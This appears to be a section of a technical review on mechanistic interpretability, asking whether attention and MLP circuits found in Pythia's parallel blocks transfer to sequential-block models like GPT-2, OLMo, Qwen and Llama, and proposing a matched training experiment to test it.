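Arithmetic is another task in which MLPs need information from heads. To answer "26 + 38 =", a model must first bring both numbers to the last position. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied this in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. All three models represent a number partly by sines and cosines with several periods, including 10 and 100, much like the small model trained on modular addition.

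The most detailed account of addition is for GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a representation of the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Layer 14 is in both ranges, but its MLP doesn't receive the output of the heads in the same layer because they run in parallel. If that MLP helps combine the numbers, it must use copies made in layer 13 or earlier.

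This order fits the prediction, but it would also fit a sequential model. GPT-J spreads both the copying and the combining over several layers, so most of the gaps are larger than one layer. Detecting a delay would require equally precise layer ranges for a sequential model, preferably one with the same number of blocks and similar training.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) covers GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. It also finds that heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, where later MLPs produce the answer. But it gives a different account of the MLPs, in which individual hidden units respond to simple patterns, such as a result within a certain range or a number with a particular last digit. Each unit adds support to the answers that fit its pattern, and the correct answer gets the most support overall.

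The two accounts of what the MLPs compute may be partly compatible, since a unit that responds to a number's last digit responds in a pattern that repeats every 10 numbers. Each paper finds its mechanism in both sequential and parallel models, so neither suggests that the two designs do arithmetic differently. Both papers support the view that, in either design, heads move the numbers and later MLPs combine them, though the specific connections between those components could still differ.

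### Singular and plural

In the newest of these studies, *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) traced how Pythia-70M, a small parallel model, predicts singular or plural verb forms such as "is" and "are". After "The dogs that the woman sees", for example, the next verb has to agree with "dogs", several words back. The researchers then repeated part of the analysis in two larger sequential models.

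They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of every attention and MLP sublayer in the model's six blocks. They then looked for features whose values clearly differed between matching singular and plural sentences, and swapped those values to see how the choice of verb changed. Their measure combined 367 pairs of verb forms, because testing only "is" and "are" could pick up features specific to that verb.

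The circuit starts with features in the embedding that mark plural nouns, which activate further plural features in the first MLP. From there, Solinsky and Pakhomov describe two routes to the verb in sentences where other words separate it from its subject. Numbering layers from zero, as they do:

- On the direct route, attention in layer 5 carries the number of the noun straight to the last position.
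- On the indirect route, attention in layer 2 first carries it to the token after the noun, often "that", and attention in layer 4 then carries it to the last position.

The direct route has a strong effect. In plural sentences, Solinsky and Pakhomov set one plural-noun feature in the first MLP to its value in singular sentences. On average, this moved an important plural-verb feature in layer 5's attention output 75% of the way to its own value in singular sentences. Layer 5 is the last block, so no MLP receives this output.

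Neither route needs an MLP to read a head's output. The direct route goes from an MLP to attention, and the indirect route adds one more attention sublayer. By the depth rule, each route needs as many blocks in a parallel model as in a sequential one. The most detailed circuit here for a parallel model therefore uses mainly connections that the parallel design doesn't affect. That might be because a parallel model favours such routes or because agreement rarely needs anything else, and one circuit in one model isn't enough to tell which.

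MLPs in later layers also take part in the circuit for some sentences. When the verb directly follows its subject, as in "The man that the dog", Pythia-70M also uses features of the MLP in layer 4, but this route can work without attention because the noun is the current token. Tigges and colleagues also describe Pythia's agreement circuits as relying mostly on MLPs, with little activity from attention heads. However, their test sentences, such as "The keys on the cabinet", separate the subject from the verb, so some head has to move the subject's number to the last token. They measured whole components rather than features, which may be why the two accounts emphasise different parts of the model.

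### The same plural marking, but an untraced circuit

Solinsky and Pakhomov then studied Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, which both have sequential blocks. They trained autoencoders only on these models' embeddings, not on their attention or MLP outputs. The table gives results for sentences like "The dogs that the woman sees". The last two columns show how far swapping the strongest feature moved the model's choice of verb from singular to plural or the reverse, where 1 is a complete shift.

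| Model | Block | Features with a clear effect | Plural made singular | Singular made plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Parallel | 8 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2b | Sequential | 3 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | Sequential | 2 | 0.46 | 0.69 |

In all three models, nearly all the important features mark plural nouns. Only one feature, in Llama, marks singular ones. The models seem to treat a noun as singular unless something marks it as plural.

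Other results matched less well. In Pythia and Gemma, removing a plural feature had a much larger effect than adding one, while in Llama the reverse was true for this kind of sentence. The larger models also used fewer features, which Solinsky and Pakhomov find encouraging for applying the method at scale. These differences don't follow block type, since sequential Gemma responds to the swaps more like parallel Pythia than like sequential Llama.

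Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the three models "represent and propagate number agreement in a conceptually similar fashion". The evidence is fairly good for similar representation, at least in the embeddings, but much weaker for similar propagation. Changing an embedding feature changes the verb in all three models, so the information evidently gets from the noun to the verb. However, the embedding comes before the first block, and the experiment in Gemma and Llama doesn't show which heads and MLPs the information passes through.

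Tracing the rest of the circuit in Gemma or Llama would require changing the method. In Pythia, Solinsky and Pakhomov look for a feature's effects only in later layers, which is enough because sublayers in the same block can't affect one another. In a sequential model, the same rule would miss every connection from attention to the MLP in its own block. The search could then find matching circuits in Pythia and Gemma simply because it never tested the connections that only Gemma can have.

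## What comparisons between model families can say about the block

Pythia differs from every well-known sequential model in several ways at once. Here it is beside four models that researchers often compare with it:

| Model | Block | Keys and values | Positions | MLP | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Parallel | One set per head | Rotary | Plain | The Pile |
| GPT-2 | Sequential | One set per head | Learned vectors | Plain | WebText |
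| OLMo 1B | Sequential | One set per head | Rotary | Gated | Large web-based mixture |
| Qwen2.5 | Sequential | Shared by groups of heads | Rotary | Gated | Alibaba's own mixture |
| Llama 3.1 | Sequential | Shared by groups of heads | Rotary | Gated | Meta's own mixture |

Qwen has a gated MLP, in which each hidden unit multiplies two different functions of the residual stream, and Pythia does not. The models also have different tokenizers and training recipes. Each of the sequential models differs from Pythia in more than its block, so if a circuit looks different in Pythia and Qwen, the block is one of many possible causes.

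Testing more sizes of Pythia doesn't help, because they all share the same row of the table. For this purpose, testing three Pythia models against three Qwen models still counts as one comparison.

Similarities between model families are easier to interpret than differences, because a difference could come from any column in the table. If a circuit has the same form in Pythia and GPT-2, then neither the parallel block nor anything else in the table prevented it.

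### One head in Qwen, dozens in Pythia

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared Pythia with Qwen2.5 and attributed the difference between them to attention. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys and values. In Pythia, every head has its own keys and values.

Venkatesh scored each head by how much ablating it reduced performance, then removed heads in a greedy order until performance had fallen by 80%. The table gives the number of ablations this took. The "shared" facts are those that all three models in a family get right.

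| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Pythia-160M couldn't do the induction task to begin with, so its figure for that task means little. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on facts, the paper's text reports eight ablations but its table reports one. Otherwise, Qwen's circuits consistently depend on far fewer heads than Pythia's, at every size.

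Some of this difference comes from how heads are counted. Venkatesh notes that ablating one key-value head in Qwen disables all the query heads that share it. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and two key-value heads per block, so a single ablation removes six query heads, or half of a block's attention. The model's five top-scoring heads for indirect objects are heads 6 to 10 of the first block, which all share a key-value head. If we count query heads, the comparison on shared facts becomes 50 against 6 instead of 50 against 1. For induction, it becomes 22 against anything from 6 to 36, depending on how many of the six ablations hit query heads that share a key-value head, so that difference might disappear.

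The fact experiments also differed between the two families. Pythia's shared set had 84 facts, posed as sentences to complete, and Qwen's had 230, posed as questions.

### How the block could produce the same result

In the two larger Qwen models, the critical heads for facts and indirect objects are all in the first block. Ablating all the attention in that block lowered accuracy on facts by 97.2% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 92.8% in Qwen2.5-7B. Venkatesh interprets this as the circuit collapsing into one bottleneck, and attributes the collapse to shared keys and values.

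The block design offers another explanation. Qwen's first MLP reads the first block's attention output, so ablating that attention changes what the MLP adds for every token, and all later blocks receive the altered vectors. The output of Pythia's first MLP depends only on the current token, so it would stay the same. Ablating first-block attention should therefore do more damage in a sequential model, even if every head has its own keys and values. GPT-2 is such a model, and when Kim and colleagues removed attention from one block at a time, removing it from the first block had by far the largest effect.

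Venkatesh's controls don't rule this out, because they ablated heads in other layers. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, used a control in the same layer. In a test on sequences such as days and months, ablating five first-block heads of OLMo 1B that looked like successor heads lowered accuracy by 80.5 percentage points, while ablating five random heads from the same block lowered it by 57.5 points on average. Much of the damage evidently came from disturbing the first block at all.

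This explanation covers only part of the data. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the top head for indirect objects is in the last block and the top head for facts is in the fifth. There is no particular reason to expect these positions from the block's design.

Venkatesh says that architecture and training can't be fully separated here, and names the data, the tokenizer and the training recipe as other differences. The paper never mentions that Pythia's blocks are parallel and Qwen's are sequential. Adding the block to the list leaves the measurements as they are. It also leaves the comparisons within Qwen untouched, since all three models have the same kind of block and the same kind of attention. What it weakens is the step from "Qwen's circuits are more concentrated" to "grouped-query attention concentrates circuits". Venkatesh calls that the most parsimonious explanation, and it does account directly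 for why one ablation can affect many query heads, but the study compares only two of four possible combinations:

| | Sequential | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values | Llama 2 7B, OLMo 1B | Pythia |
| Shared keys and values | Qwen2.5 | Falcon-7B |

Running the same ablations on the other two combinations of attention type and block would be an easy check. If attention type is responsible, Llama 2 7B should resemble Pythia, and Falcon-7B should resemble Qwen. If the block is responsible, Llama 2 7B should resemble Qwen, and Falcon-7B should resemble Pythia. The training data would still differ, so the results couldn't prove either explanation, but they could make one less likely. Venkatesh proposes training matched models with and without grouped-query attention, which would test the attention hypothesis properly as long as both had the same block.

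### When circuits form in three models

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed three models through training. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are dense models, while OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture of experts that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Pythia was trained on the Pile. Xu describes the other two as trained on DCLM, a filtered web corpus, although the companion paper calls OLMo's data only "DCLM-aligned".

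Xu measured where each head attends at eight to ten checkpoints per model. Xu classed a head as an induction head if it gave the correct earlier token at least 50 times as much attention as a typical other position. Xu also counted attention sinks, heads that attend mostly to the first token of the text regardless of its content.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Parallel | Sequential | Sequential |
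| Tokens seen when three induction heads exist | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| Tokens seen when half of all heads are sinks | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |
| Growth of sinks | Gradual | Sudden | Gradual |
| Share of sinks at the end | 57.8% | 80.9% | 75.8% |

The 20 billion figure for OLMoE comes from its earliest published checkpoint, so its induction heads may have formed sooner. In OLMo, the share of sinks jumped from 7.4% to 70.3% between two neighbouring checkpoints.

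Which heads made up the induction circuit also changed during training. The heads that first passed the test and those that passed at the end overlapped by only 0.29 to 0.33. In Pythia, three early induction heads turned into sinks. Ablating them lowered accuracy on an induction test by 10.2 points when the circuit formed but made almost no difference at the end of training. Two of OLMoE's strongest early induction heads instead began attending to earlier copies of the current token, which is also useful for induction. Xu ablated one of these two separately, and it still mattered.

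Comparing Pythia with OLMo doesn't isolate the effect of the corpus, because Pythia's blocks are parallel and OLMo's are sequential. The models also differ in their MLPs, heads per block (8 and 16) and training length (300 billion tokens and about 3 trillion). Xu writes that the comparison "isolates the corpus" because both models are dense and have about a billion parameters. Xu later concedes that data and architecture vary together in the timing of sinks, but never mentions the block. OLMo and OLMoE are both sequential, so the block doesn't confound the comparison between dense models and mixtures of experts.

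One of Xu's results shows that the block design could easily matter without anyone noticing. The earliest block in which sinks ever appeared was the third in OLMo and OLMoE, and the fifth in Pythia. Xu suggests that a sink is useful only once earlier layers have mixed information from different positions. If the number of sublayers that can act one after another is what matters, the block design would fit this difference, because the two sequential blocks before the third allow a chain of four sublayers, as do the four parallel blocks before Pythia's fifth.

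This may well be a coincidence. Each model has one training run, and OLMoE's third block had no sinks until about 2.5 trillion tokens into training, more than eight times the total Pythia was trained on. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B would be a better test, because they also use parallel blocks. A sink in the third block of either would count against the idea.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), the first paper in Xu's series, makes a similar comparison on a smaller scale. Of the 30 heads its method ranked highest, six attended mainly to the first token in Pythia-160M and none did in a GPT-2-sized model trained on another web corpus, FineWeb. The paper suggests that the Pile's use of a special first token may be the reason. As before, the two models also differ in their blocks, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the block from that of the data.

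### Sequential models also differ from one another

Xu's study of tasks, *Pattern Selectivity*, has a feature that most cross-family comparisons lack, which is two sequential models. For each kind of head in the indirect-object circuit, Xu picked out heads by their attention patterns and replaced their outputs with averages. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
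|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |

Pythia depends most on previous-token heads, OLMo on S-inhibition heads and OLMoE on name-movers. OLMo and OLMoE have the same kind of block, so differences of this size arise without any change to it. Comparing only Pythia and OLMo therefore can't show that the block caused their difference.

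The positive figure for Pythia's name-movers is surprising, because Tigges and colleagues had found that such heads supply much of the direct effect in Pythia. The methods differ, though. A head that attends to "Mary" may raise or lower that name's score, and selecting heads by attention alone doesn't separate the two kinds. When Xu ablated name-movers and S-inhibition heads together, Pythia's logit difference fell from +4.00 to −0.47, which means the wrong name scored higher. The heads do matter, but how much depends on what else the experimenter removes.

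All three models were 99.6% accurate on year ranges before ablation. Ablating the five heads in each model that attended most to the start year lowered Pythia's accuracy by 69 points, OLMoE's by 5 and OLMo's by less than 1. OLMo's preference for valid years shrank by about two-fifths, even though its accuracy barely changed. Pythia's five heads are in layers 4, 6, 7, 8 and 11 out of 16, counting from zero. These locations are a useful starting point for tracing the MLPs that read the year, but Xu ablated only heads, so the experiment doesn't show where those MLPs are.

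### An expectation nobody has tested

In an appendix to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) describe a transformer with GPT-2's sequential block. They note that Pythia's block is parallel and say they expect this to have no strong effect, but they don't test this expectation.

The assumption is reasonable for the experiments Sutter and colleagues ran. They study causal abstraction, testing whether a network carries out a given simple algorithm. A researcher chooses a variable in the algorithm, finds a matching part of the network's internal state, and checks whether changing one has the same effect as changing the other. Sutter and colleagues made these changes between blocks, at the middle layer of Pythia models, so the connections inside a block hardly matter to the test, though they matter a great deal to a claim about edges.

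Whether a parallel and a sequential model match the same algorithm depends on how each network's state is mapped to the algorithm's variables. In one study, a flexible enough nonlinear map matched even Pythia models with random weights almost perfectly to an algorithm for identifying indirect objects. If two models both match an algorithm under such a map, this is no evidence that they have anything in common. A comparison would need to restrict the map, for example to linear functions, and include untrained models as a control.

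Biderman and colleagues' claim that the parallel technique does "not harm performance" is about how well the models predict text, not about their circuits.

### A test that would isolate the block

The following design is the author's own proposal and doesn't come from a published study. It uses four groups of models with the same stream width, 144 heads and 36,864 MLP hidden units:

| Group | Blocks | Heads per block | Hidden units per block | Longest chain |
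|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 12 | 12 | 3,072 | 24 |
| Parallel | 12 | 12 | 3,072 | 12 |
| Deep parallel | 24 | 6 | 1,536 | 24 |
| Deep sequential | 24 | 6 | 1,536 | 48 |

The longest chain in the deep parallel models is as long as the one in the ordinary sequential models. The deep parallel models also have thinner blocks, so the deep sequential group serves as a control for the effect of thinner blocks alone.

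Everything else stays the same, including the data, tokenizer, rotary positions, attention type, MLP type and training recipe. A sequential and a parallel model of equal depth can start from identical weights, because the weights have the same shapes in both kinds of block. They can also train on the same text in the same order. Wang's initialization scheme includes a factor meant for parallel blocks, so it would be sensible to use one scheme throughout and repeat a few runs with the other scheme.

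Each group needs several random seeds, perhaps five, which makes 20 training runs. As a precedent, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) studied how heads vary between seeds in small language models while holding most training choices fixed. Its largest models had 12 layers of 12 heads and were trained on 9 billion tokens. Pilot runs can be much smaller. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) retrained Pythia-14M and saved it every 100 steps to watch induction heads form. It used the Pile, as the original run had, but in a different order and on different hardware, and it treats the result as a separate training run.

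The comparison should include tasks where the block's design is expected to affect the circuit, along with controls where it isn't. Induction and indirect object identification serve as controls because they need mainly chains of attention heads. Completing year ranges is the main test, because GPT-2's circuit for it uses the step from attention to the MLP in the same block. Markov chain tasks check the search method. The known circuits for them in two-block sequential models use that step, so a search that misses it there can't be trusted elsewhere.

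For each model, the researcher would run at least three circuit searches with the correct graph, as Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend, and test the circuits edge by edge. A head in one seed has no fixed counterpart in another, so the researcher has to compare roles, such as "copies the start year" or "raises later years", and the connections between them. The researcher should ignore the one-block delay that the parallel design guarantees.

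Two sequential models with different seeds won't have identical circuits, and this gives the standard for transfer. A circuit transfers if one found in a parallel model predicts a sequential model's circuit about as well as one from another sequential seed does. The possible results would then mean different things:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Circuits differ no more between block types than between seeds, once the guaranteed delay is set aside | Evidence for transfer |
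| Both parallel groups consistently use heads for a job that both sequential groups give to MLPs | Evidence against transfer on that task |
| Only the 12-block parallel models lack a circuit | They probably lack depth, and deeper parallel models may be a good guide |
| Both deep groups differ from both 12-block groups | The shape of the network matters more than the block |
| Seeds of the same kind hardly agree | Circuits don't transfer reliably even between sequential models |

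The first result would be convincing only if the models also did the task equally well and the same method had detected the difference on Markov chains. Adding a version of each group with grouped-query attention would double the work, but it would also test Venkatesh's hypothesis.

No paper appears to have released a pair of language models suited to this test. The closest are the sequential and parallel models that Zhang and colleagues trained for *Ladder-Residual*, but they did not compare the models' circuits. Tracing the year-range circuit in those models would show whether the circuits visibly differ, but with only one training run of each kind, it couldn't show whether the block caused any difference.
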